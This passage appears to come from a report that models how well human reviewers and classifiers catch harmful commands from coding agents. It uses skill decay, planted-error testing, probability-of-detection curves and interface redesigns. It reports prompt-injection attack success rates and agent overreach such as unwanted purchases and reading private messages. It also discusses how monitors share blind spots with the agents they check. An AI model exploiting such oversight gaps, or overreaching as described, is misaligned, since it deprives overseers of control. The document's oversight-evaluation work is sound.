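Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual. Her argument is convincing, but she gives no rate of decay that an analyst could put into a risk model.

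Approving commands all day may not maintain a reviewer's skill at spotting harmful ones. The reviewer in the worked case makes 100,000 decisions a year but catches only about 6 of the 100 harmful requests, so they practise a correct rejection about once every two months. Requiring more paperwork may not keep reviewers attentive. Plants used to make operators write down readings for this purpose, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

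The shortage of practice gets worse as an AI system improves. A very good reviewer who catches 80% of harmful requests would have 80 real cases a year to learn from if the agent made 100 such requests, but only 8 if a better agent made 10. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, might require the greatest investment in training.

Rarity also makes reviewers more reluctant to reject requests, which an analyst could easily mistake for fading skill. As with long sessions, false calls help to distinguish the two. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 50% while the share of false calls stayed the same, a sensitivity of 3 would have fallen to about 2.2.

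Other reviewers may never have had the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. She also doubted that classroom teaching could provide those skills, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Siddique similarly says that safety engineers develop judgement by comparing their predictions with what happens. A specialist can memorise a safety standard without understanding the machine well enough to recognise a new kind of failure.

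Junior programmers who have always worked with an agent could end up in that position and may not notice. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The study compared work done with and without an assistant, so it doesn't show whether the people using one had failed to learn. But misplaced confidence would make a junior reviewer less likely to ask for help with a command they didn't understand.

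Whether a reviewer has lost a skill or never had it matters for training. A refresher may be enough for a former database engineer who has forgotten some commands, but someone who has never run a database needs to learn the job. The difference also affects how long a measurement taken at launch stays valid, because the first reviewers probably used to do the work by hand. Suppose these veterans catch 77% of harmful requests and newcomers catch 50%. Once newcomers make up half the team, the average catch rate is about 63%, and the credit has fallen from 4.3 to 2.7 even though no reviewer has become worse.

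### A model of decay and refreshers

For reviewers who had the skill at the start, an analyst can assume that the catch rate drifts from its initial value towards a floor:

c(t) = f + (c₀ − f) × e^(−t/τ)

Here c₀ is the catch rate just after training, f is the floor, and t is the time since training in months. The time constant τ (tau) is how long it takes for the gap between the catch rate and the floor to shrink to 37% of its original size. If a refresher every T months fully restores the skill, the average catch rate is:

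average catch rate = f + (c₀ − f) × (τ / T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

Suppose a team starts at 0.8, the floor is 0.5 and the time constant is 12 months. These values are invented, and a company would have to replace them with measurements of its own reviewers.

| Time between refreshers | Catch rate just before a refresher | Average catch rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.78 | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
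| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 0.61 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| No refreshers, after several years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

An analyst who kept using the launch value of 0.8 would predict that 20 of 100 harmful requests get through each year, but with yearly refreshers about 31 would. Quarterly refreshers would stop about eight of those 31. Monthly refreshers would stop only about two more, so the extra sessions might not be worth the reviewers' time.

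Engineers use similar reasoning for a standby pump, which can break without anyone noticing until they test it or need it. If the pump fails at a constant rate λ and engineers test it every T months, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly λT/2. For reviewers, the average loss is roughly (c₀ − f) × T/(2τ) when refreshers are frequent. Halving the time between tests or refreshers roughly halves both quantities.

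However, a training session may restore only part of a skill, whereas engineers can usually repair a pump that fails its test. If each refresher recovered half of the lost skill, the long-run average would be 0.62 with yearly sessions and 0.72 with quarterly ones. The credits would fall to 2.6 and 3.5.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual by choice at night unless managers were there. The equivalent for reviewers might be writing and running some commands themselves. Bainbridge also argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate unknown faults.

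Two measurements aren't enough to fit the curve. Suppose the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in six months without a refresher. That drop fits both a floor of 0.5 with a time constant of about 15 months and a floor of 0.3 with a time constant of about 27 months. After three years, the catch rate would be 0.53 with the first pair of values and 0.43 with the second. The company would need at least a third measurement, preferably much later, to tell them apart.

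Lost awareness and fading skill make little difference for the coding-agent reviewer in the worked case. Their catch rate is already about 6%, so even if it fell to zero, the credit would only drop from 1.06 to 1. Fading skill matters to companies whose reviewers had high catch rates to begin with.

### When reviewers learn the system's faults

Experience can also raise the catch rate. Someone who reviews the same agent for months may notice that it often mishandles file names with spaces, and start checking every command that contains such a name. This knowledge helps only while the agent keeps making that mistake.

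Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether a checker tends to miss the same errors that a system makes. Applied to a reviewer, the coincident-failure ratio is:

ρ = miss probability for the system's own errors / miss probability for errors from an independent source

A ratio above 1 means the reviewer is especially bad at spotting this system's errors, perhaps because its explanations are misleading. A reviewer who has learned how the system tends to behave should have a ratio below 1.

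Suppose reviewers miss 20% of their agent's harmful requests and 40% of harmful requests from elsewhere, a ratio of 0.5. The credit is 1/0.2, or 5. If the company installs a new model whose faults are unfamiliar, reviewers could miss 40% of its harmful requests, and the credit would fall to 2.5. Harm could increase for a while even if the new model is better. If the old model made 100 harmful requests a year and the new one makes 60, the number getting through would rise from 20 a year to 24 until the reviewers learned the new faults.

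How much this matters depends on how often the company changes models. If the miss probability moved from 40% back towards 20% with a time constant of three months, it would average about 25% with a new model every year (a credit of 4) and about 29% with a new model every six months (a credit of 3.5). Reviewers could take much longer to learn if they rarely found out about the errors they had missed.

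Familiarity with an agent's errors can also hide fading skill. The reviewers might still miss only 20% of their agent's usual errors while their miss probability for unfamiliar ones rose from 40% to 60%. Their measured credit would stay at 5 until a new model arrived with different faults, and then it could fall to 1.7. A company should therefore retest its reviewers whenever it replaces the model, and its earlier tests should include some errors that the old model never made.

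## Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The worked case's catch rate of about 6% is the rate for paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, adjusted for a longer shift. The company could replace it with its own measurement by putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Engineers have tested aircraft inspectors in much the same way since the 1970s, using metal parts with known cracks.

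### Why engineers fit a curve

Technicians can search a wing for cracks with ultrasound or with a probe that induces eddy currents in the metal and detects where a crack disturbs them. Engineers test technicians by giving them specimens, some cracked, and recording which cracks they find. Long cracks are usually easier to find than short ones, so the overall share found depends heavily on which cracks the engineers include.

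The US Air Force also needs to know how large a crack its technicians might miss. *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (Berens and Hovey, 1981) explains that after each inspection, engineers assume the longest crack that could have been missed is still there. They predict how fast it will grow and schedule the next inspection at half the flying time the crack would need to reach a critical length.

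The usual result of a test is a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the catch rate for each crack length:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

Here a is the length of the crack, and b0 and b1 are constants that the analyst fits to the hits and misses. Doubling the length multiplies the odds of detection by 2 to the power of b1. For one combination of aircraft structure and inspection method, Berens and Hovey used −2.9 for b0 and 1.7 for b1, with lengths in millimetres. Technicians would then find about 50% of 5.5 mm cracks, 73% of 10 mm cracks and 90% of 20 mm cracks.

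Berens and Hovey chose this formula after comparing seven on Air Force data. Earlier analysts had sorted cracks into ranges of length and calculated a separate catch rate for each range. In one test, a range contained only one crack. The inspection found it, but a single success shows only that the catch rate is at least 5%, with 95% confidence. A fitted curve avoids this problem because it uses all the results.

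Engineers often reduce the curve to one length. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability*, part of a handbook on aircraft design, defines a90 as the crack size that inspectors detect 90% of the time. With the formula above:

a90 = exp((ln 9 − b0) / b1)

Because b0 and b1 are estimates, a90 is uncertain. Engineers therefore also calculate a90/95, the upper 95% confidence limit on a90. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of these limits would be at or above the true a90.

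This limit can be far too cautious. Berens and Hovey simulated repeated tests of an inspection with a true a90 of 25.4 mm. Half of the tests gave an a90/95 above 71 mm, and a tenth gave one above 380 mm. An engineer who ran only one test could not tell how far off its result was. Berens and Hovey concluded that single numbers like these have limited practical use, so a company that tests its reviewers should keep the whole curve.

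### What the Air Force found

In the 1970s, the Air Force ran an unusually large test, nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel". According to Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), the Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. Engineers then took the specimens apart to find and measure the cracks. The data cover about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks.

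Some technicians made almost no false calls, while others reported cracks in nearly all the crack-free places they checked. Catch rates also varied widely, and the combinations of the two rates covered almost the whole possible range. Swets and colleagues saw no sign of any control over how much evidence a technician required before reporting a crack.

The bases also differed in how well their technicians could tell cracked metal from sound metal. Swets and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average scores ranged from about 0.55 at the worst base to 0.95 at the best, equivalent to sensitivities of roughly 0.2 and 2.3 in the signal detection model. Technicians at the same base performed similarly, so training, supervision or some other local condition may explain much of the gap.

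A later study of steam generator inspections also found large differences between technicians. For one typical fault, the catch rate was 69% at one standard deviation below the average and 93% at one standard deviation above it, and about a third of the technicians fell outside that range. Those two rates would give oversight credits of 3.2 and 14.

A company with several review teams therefore can't test one team and apply the result to the rest. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* (Spencer, Borgonovi and colleagues, 1993) treats each site as a single data point when estimating differences between sites, however many inspections take place there. By its figures, a company with 30 teams would have to test 16, chosen at random, for a 90% chance of including at least one of the three most extreme teams.

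### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose a risk model depends on a credit of 10, which requires a catch rate of 90%. A reviewer whose true catch rate was exactly 90% would catch 29 planted errors in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Because this is below 0.05, 29 catches out of 29 support a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A run of 28 isn't enough, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052.

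For any catch rate c, the number of catches needed without a miss is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Catch rate to support | Credit | Catches needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

At high catch rates, the test needs about three planted errors per unit of credit. If the company in the worked case planted one error per shift, at 250 shifts a year, it would need more than a year without a single miss to support a credit of 100.

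Good reviewers can easily fail such a test. Someone with a true catch rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors. If the company allows one miss, it needs 46 planted errors to support the same 90% catch rate. It has to choose the number of errors in advance, because a company that kept adding errors until its reviewer passed would no longer have 95% confidence in the result.

A company needs far fewer planted errors to show that a reviewer is bad. If the reviewer in the worked case missed all 29 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that the reviewer's catch rate was below 10% and their credit below 1.11. A company that doubts the low starting estimate can therefore check it within a few weeks.

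These calculations assume that all the planted errors are equally hard to spot. A reviewer who catches 29 obvious errors has not shown that they can catch subtle ones. AFGROW notes that NASA tests its suppliers' inspectors on cracks of a single size, while the Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve of detection probability against crack size.

When the result is a mixture of hits and misses, the analyst can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion:

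[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval covers only sampling error. For the testers' 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment (143 of 1,053), it runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%, which gives a credit between 1.13 and 1.19.

The formula also assumes independent trials. That is reasonable for Anthropic's experiment, but a company is more likely to test a few people many times. If it wants to predict how other reviewers would perform, it should replace n with an effective sample size:

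effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of planted errors per reviewer and r is the correlation between results from the same person. Suppose five reviewers each face 200 planted errors and r is 0.1. The 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the interval around a catch rate of 13.6% widens to about 7–26%. If the company wants to know the catch rate of only those five reviewers, it doesn't need this correction.

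### Choosing a scale and building the errors

Crack length is easy to measure, but a harmful request has no obvious size. The company needs a scale for how conspicuous the harm is, and it can't base that scale on the reviewers it is about to test.

To score how conspicuous each planted error is, the company could tell experienced engineers from outside the review team that a request is harmful and time how long they take to explain why. The conspicuousness score, a, could be 60 divided by the median time in seconds, so a harm that they explain in 10 seconds scores 6 and one that takes two minutes scores 0.5. If reviewers don't catch a larger share of high-scoring errors than low-scoring ones, the company needs another scale.

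Two requests with the same score can differ in how easy they are to catch. Berens and Hovey found that cracks of equal length also differ in this way, and they define the POD at each length as the average over all cracks of that length. The company should therefore plant several different errors at each level instead of repeating one.

Spencer and colleagues recommend at least 60 flaws, spread over the range of sizes over which the catch rate rises. Thirty are usually enough if the engineers already know that range, but they rarely do. The sizes can be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which puts more of them among the small flaws.

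It is hard to make planted errors realistic. Engineers can cut a notch of an exact length into a test specimen, but a notch differs from a crack that grew in service. Similarly, an invented error could lack the agent's usual style or the confident explanation that makes its mistakes persuasive. The best source is probably harmful requests the agent has already made, with names and file paths changed to fit a current task. At least two engineers should confirm that each request would do damage.

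### Running the test in live work

Airports already use threat image projection to test baggage screeners during normal work. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can use these records to calculate each screener's catch rate under real working conditions, including queues.

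Unlike a picture of a bomb, a planted delete command could do real damage if it ran, so the company's software must discard every planted request, whichever button the reviewer clicks.

Planted errors should arrive at random times, including the last hour of the shift. At one per shift, the reviewer would see 60 in about 12 weeks. Planting them more often would give an answer sooner, but it would also make harmful requests less rare.

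Even one planted error per shift would raise the share of harmful requests from 1 in 1,000 to about 3.5 in 1,000. An ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 would catch 15% of them at the lower rate and about 27% at the higher one. The company should therefore use the measured catch rate only while it keeps planting errors.

### Counting false calls

Berens and Hovey left false calls out of their analysis because they considered a missed crack more serious. Spencer and colleagues count false calls, and recommend about three sound places for every flawed one, mixed so that the technician has no reason to expect either.

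A live queue supplies many sound requests, but most look so routine that almost anyone would approve them. Ghanem recommends adding controls that resemble the planted errors but contain no flaw. For example, the company could pair the stray-tilde command with a version that puts the tilde in quotation marks and so deletes only the intended file. A reviewer who rejects both versions is reacting to the odd symbol without understanding what it does.

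Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of the planted errors, but one rejects 5% of the matched controls and the other rejects 50%. Their sensitivities on these difficult requests are about 1.9 and 0.25, so the second reviewer is close to guessing. The company should also have someone check a sample of the ordinary requests each reviewer rejects, to find out how much sound work the reviewers are delaying.

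### Weighting the curve by the errors the system makes

The planted errors show how the catch rate depends on conspicuousness, but the company chose the mix. To estimate the catch rate for real errors, the analyst multiplies the rate at each level by the share of real harmful requests at that level and adds up the results:

catch rate = sum of (share of real errors at each level × POD at that level)

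Berens and Hovey use the same idea when they combine the POD curve with the sizes of the cracks present in a structure. If the structure has few long cracks, even a poor inspection leaves little chance that one goes unnoticed.

Suppose a company fits a curve to its results and gets −1 for b0 and 1.5 for b1. These invented values describe a much better reviewer than the one in the worked case. The table compares an old agent that makes 100 harmful requests a year with a new one that makes 40.

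| Time an expert needs to find the harm | Score (a) | Catch rate | Old agent's harmful requests | New agent's harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 | 84% | 40 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 51% | 40 | 15 |
| 2 minutes | 0.5 | 12% | 20 | 20 |

The reviewer would catch 56% of the old agent's harmful requests, which gives a credit of 2.3. If the company had planted only errors that an expert could find in 10 seconds, it would have measured a catch rate of 84% and calculated a credit of 6.4.

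The real mix is hard to find because nobody sees most of the errors the reviewer misses. The company could have experts examine a random sample of requests at length, but if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, they would have to read 10,000 to find about ten.

A method that takes less work is to divide the number of real errors caught at each level by the catch rate there. If the reviewer caught 34 real errors at the top level, there were probably about 40. At the bottom level, two catches give an estimate of about 17 errors, but a third would raise it to 26. The method is therefore least reliable at the bottom level, where the errors matter most.

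### Where the comparison with cracks breaks down

Aircraft inspectors usually get another chance to find a crack that was too short to detect, because the crack grows and the Air Force schedules the next inspection before the crack should become critical. A coding agent's harmful command runs as soon as the reviewer approves it. A 90% catch rate may therefore be good enough for a crack that inspectors will look for again, but it would let a tenth of harmful commands run.

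Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, perhaps because they refer to a project that doesn't exist. If they recognise a share k of them and reject all of those, the test gives:

measured catch rate = k + (1 − k) × true catch rate

With a true catch rate of 20% and a k of 30%, the company would measure 44% and assign a credit of 1.8 instead of the correct 1.25. The company can get a rough estimate of k by asking reviewers afterwards which requests they thought were tests, provided it also counts how often they suspected genuine requests of being tests.

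Ghanem advises keeping test errors secret and replacing them regularly. Anthropic took a similar precaution when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested its classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used one set of attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on another set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

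Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. The same caution applies to a human reviewer's score on planted errors. The company should also keep some planted errors away from whoever trains the reviewers, so it can tell whether the reviewers have learned to spot harm in general or only the examples from training.

### When the remaining errors are harder to see

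An AI system's errors can become harder to see as earlier ones are found, unlike cracks. Developers notice obvious mistakes first and train the system to avoid them, so the remaining ones tend to be subtler. The new agent in the table makes 60 fewer harmful requests than the old one but just as many of the subtlest kind. So the reviewer's overall catch rate falls from 56% to 35%, and the credit from 2.3 to 1.5, although their skill hasn't changed.

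The upgrade still reduces the number of harmful requests that get through, from about 44 a year to 26, but an analyst who kept the old credit would have predicted 17. This drop in the catch rate is separate from the effect of rarity, which would probably lower it further.

Training can also more directly make errors harder to see. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people approve of, and a wrong answer that looks right can get as much approval as a correct one. In 2024, researchers reported that this kind of training made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers on difficult reading and programming tasks, though the model had become no better at the tasks. A company that trained its agent on its own reviewers' approvals could produce the same effect, because every harmful request the reviewers mistakenly approved would count as a good example.

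A second model may not solve the problem, whether it writes the planted errors or looks for the ones that reviewers missed. Ghanem cites a later finding by Goel and colleagues that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second model might therefore miss the errors that the agent is likely to make. Planted errors should also come from real incidents and from engineers who know the system.

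After each upgrade, the company should score a sample of the new agent's errors and recalculate the average. It may also need to plant subtler errors. If the new agent's typical error takes an expert ten minutes to find, the fitted curve gives a catch rate of about 1%. That figure is an extrapolation, because the hardest errors in the original test took two minutes.

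## Redesigning the review so that people catch more

A company that has measured a poor catch rate can use the same event tree to decide what to change. Suppose the reviewer fails to detect 50% of harmful requests, fails to understand 20% of those they detect, wrongly approves 10% of those they understand and almost never clicks the wrong button. The catch rate is then 36% and the oversight credit is 1.6. Halving the detection failures would raise the credit to 2.2. Halving the failures to understand would raise it only to 1.7, and making the buttons clearer would leave it almost unchanged.

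### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

A cognitive forcing function is a step in the software that makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions on 199 crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Another group waited 30 seconds for the advice, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

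When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice and explanation right away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing functions, the figure was 27%, and the three designs did not differ significantly. People who worked without any AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and their accuracy over all the meals barely changed (57% against 56%). Because they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. That difference could be due to chance. But if the coding-agent reviewer's accuracy on sound requests fell by the same five points, the reviewer would make about 20 more false calls a shift.

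Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching*, found a similar trade-off in three experiments where online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying the AI's advice, or showing it only when it contradicted the participant's first answer, did not significantly change overall accuracy. Participants resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more correct advice. When they had to ask for a plain "match" or "mismatch" verdict, they followed it more than when it appeared automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

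The coding-agent reviewer has to see the command, so the company could withhold only the agent's reason for it. The reviewer would first state what the command would change, then read the reason. If this cut the odds of a miss by a factor of about four, as forcing did in the meal experiment, the catch rate would rise from 6% to 21% and the credit from 1.06 to 1.27. An extra 15 seconds per request would add 100 minutes to a shift that has 19 minutes to spare, so the company would have to shorten the queue first.

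### Explanations that are quick to check

Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat an AI's explanation as a general sign of competence, so that its mere presence can make them rely on the AI more. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people notice when the AI's reasoning was wrong.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on how hard the explanation is to check. Across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. People can probably check a worked answer quickly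 in both tasks. A Microsoft (2024) review of about 50 papers similarly favours explanations designed to help people verify answers, along with statements of uncertainty and the AI's critiques of its own answers.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed less accurately after seeing a biased model's advice. Explanations did not fully correct this.

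Checking a coding agent's claim that a command "only clears temporary files" takes as long as checking the command itself. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, can list the files that the command would delete, and a reviewer can check that list in a few seconds. For the command with the stray tilde, the list would show the user's whole home directory.

### Feedback, breaks and reasons

People may also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both, it did 0.3 better, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only 10 of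 the studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Reviewers rarely learn about the real errors they miss, so planted errors are the most practical source of feedback. They also make harmful requests less rare. With ten planted errors per shift, an ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 would catch about 53% of harmful requests instead of 15%, assuming that reviewers take a planted error as seriously as a real one. Reviewing the ten would take nine minutes at 54 seconds each. The company should give feedback on planted errors and mistaken rejections, but not after every routine approval, because that would keep reminding reviewers how rare harm is.

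Breaks and rotation target the decline in a reviewer's catch rate over a session. Suppose a good reviewer's catch rate starts at 80% and falls towards 50%, with the gap between the current rate and 50% halving every 15 minutes. The average over six hours without a break is 52%. If the reviewer worked in half-hour sessions and recovered fully between them, the average would be 66%, and the credit would rise from 2.1 to 3.0. Two people could take turns at the queue and do other work in between, which adds no review hours but interrupts both of them all day.

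The evidence for breaks comes mainly from laboratory tasks like Mackworth's clock, and breaks may not help reviewers who have simply learned to expect harmless requests. Even if breaks fully restored reviewers' performance, the average catch rate in the worked case would rise only from about 6% to 11.5%.

Many companies ask for a reason only when someone rejects a request, which makes approval the easier choice, especially near the end of a shift. Asking for a reason for approvals too would remove the imbalance, but a reviewer could type "looks fine" 400 times a day without checking anything. It would be better to ask a question whose answer software can verify, such as which folder the command will change. There is little evidence that giving reasons helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) credit Buçinca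 and colleagues with showing that people rely on AI less when they must consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three designs in Buçinca's meal experiment asked people to do that.

### Approving plans instead of commands

A company can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. If the day's 400 commands belonged to 20 plans, the reviewer would have 18 minutes for each plan instead of 54 seconds for each command. Harmful cases would also be less rare among the items reviewed, because up to 2% of the plans would lead to a harmful command.

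A higher rejection rate, such as the 39% for Claude Code's plans, doesn't necessarily mean a higher catch rate. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random, without reading them, would catch 39% of the harmful ones, for a credit of 1.6, but would also reject 39% of the sound ones. To show that plan review works better, a company would have to plant errors in plans and count both catches and false calls.

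Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted one error in each of three plans. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, some had to say how the result would differ if a step changed, some did both and the rest did neither. Those who only identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was significant only against the group that imagined changes, not against the group with no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were linked to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found imagining changes more helpful than identifying assumptions.

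A plan also can't reveal an error that the agent makes while carrying it out. "Delete the temporary file" is a sound plan, but the stray tilde appears only in the command. In 76 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent pursued the wrong goal, which a plan might reveal. If a company's harmful requests had the same mix of errors and plans exposed only the wrong goals, a perfect plan reviewer would earn a credit of 1.4. Plan approval therefore needs to be paired with a check on commands, such as software that confines the agent to the files named in the plan.

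### Letting users write rules in advance

Users could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

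One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided on only the 10 actions a model had escalated, including all 7 unwanted ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions blocked | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
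| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 2.5 |
| Model escalates some actions | 10 | 54% | 2.2 |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 40% | 1.7 |

The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions. People who had to approve every action approved 40% of the same unwanted actions. Yan could not tell why the rule-writers were more lenient. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already made them safe, since participants reported high control under all three designs.

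Choosing "never" for private data would have worked well, because every action involving it in the simulation was unwanted, but only 10 of 35 people did so. The rules also saved little time. The total, including writing them, was about 129 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything, and the difference could be due to chance.

The simulation put nobody's money or data at risk, and 39% of the actions were unwanted, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the worked case. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group to even out the group sizes, though the original random sample gave a similar result. The credits are therefore useful for comparing the designs but not for a risk model. A company could avoid the "ask" problem by having its security staff write firm rules for the clearest cases, such as never letting an agent delete a production backup.

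### Handing routine checks to software

Software such as Anthropic's classifier, which caught 89% of the dangerous commands, could also handle routine requests and leave the consequential ones to people. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws.

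Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the automated reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, since automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%, a credit of 3.3.

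Shared blind spots are the main technical objection. Ghanem writes the chance that an error gets past both the system that makes it and the system that checks it as:

escape probability = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the agent tends to make them. Suppose half of the worked case's requests are easy and half are hard. On easy work, 0.02% of the agent's requests are harmful and the checker misses 2% of those. On hard work, 0.18% are harmful and the checker misses 20% of those. About 18 harmful requests a year then get through, compared with the 11 you would get by multiplying the average rates of 0.1% and 11%. The credit is therefore 5.5 instead of 9.

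Buying the checker from another company may not help much, because different developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem suggests adding tools that work differently from AI models, such as fixed rules or formal proofs, for the errors they can cover. He hypothesizes that AI systems which build, defend and test software will fail together, but he doesn't claim to have established this.

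Wang and colleagues add that a model has no access to what a user left unsaid, and that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead its checker too. They also argued in April 2026 that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's change of default in August weakens that argument from industry practice, though Claude Code still returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

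People who see only escalated requests would also get less practice and need refreshers. They can still miss unwanted actions that are escalated. In Yan's experiment, the model sent people every unwanted action, and they approved 46% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, but its own experiment gives little reason to expect them to do it well unless real stakes make them much more careful.

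Accountability can also become unclear. If the classifier approves a command that wipes a database, the people who might be accountable include the reviewer who never saw it, the manager who chose the settings and the vendor that built the model. Ghanem argues that current governance rules don't allow an organisation to delegate accountability to a machine, so it should name the person who answers for the automated decisions. He would decide how much to automate based on an action's consequences, reversibility and urgency, how easily someone can verify it and whether an attacker might be involved. By those criteria, software could approve a change to a scratch file, while a person should approve the deletion of a customer database.

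### Ranking the changes by evidence

The table runs from the changes with the strongest evidence of benefit to those with the weakest.

| Change | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated blocking of dangerous commands | 1,053 paid professional testers for comparison | Large gain, but a vendor reported it |
| Making errors less rare | Airport screeners, radiologists and laboratory participants | More catches; the value of added feedback is uncertain |
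| Breaks | Observers in laboratory watching tasks | Detection recovered; the gain for approval queues is unknown |
| Quick-to-check explanations | Participants in laboratory-style tasks | Less reliance on wrong advice |
| Judging before seeing advice | Crowd workers and other online participants | Less reliance on wrong advice, but more rejection of right advice |
| Questions about a plan | Online participants | No significant gain over asking nothing |
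| Reasons for every approval | No direct test among these studies | Unknown |
| Rules written by users | Online participants | Fewer unwanted actions blocked |

The evidence on judging first, plan questions and user-written rules comes entirely from crowd workers and other online participants. Engineers guarding their own company's systems might respond differently, so a company should test a change on its own reviewers before claiming any credit for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 40%, it would need about 80 planted errors under the old design and 80 under the new, or more if a few reviewers supply most of the results.

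## Combining the estimates into one credit

A reviewer can let a harmful request through because time runs out or because they judge it wrongly. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method has a separate term for each failure, and the analyst combines the two like this:

miss probability = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)(1 − Pⱼ)

Pₜ is the probability of running out of time, and Pⱼ is the probability that someone with enough time makes the wrong judgement. The formula treats every timeout as a miss, so it suits a queue in which expired requests run automatically.

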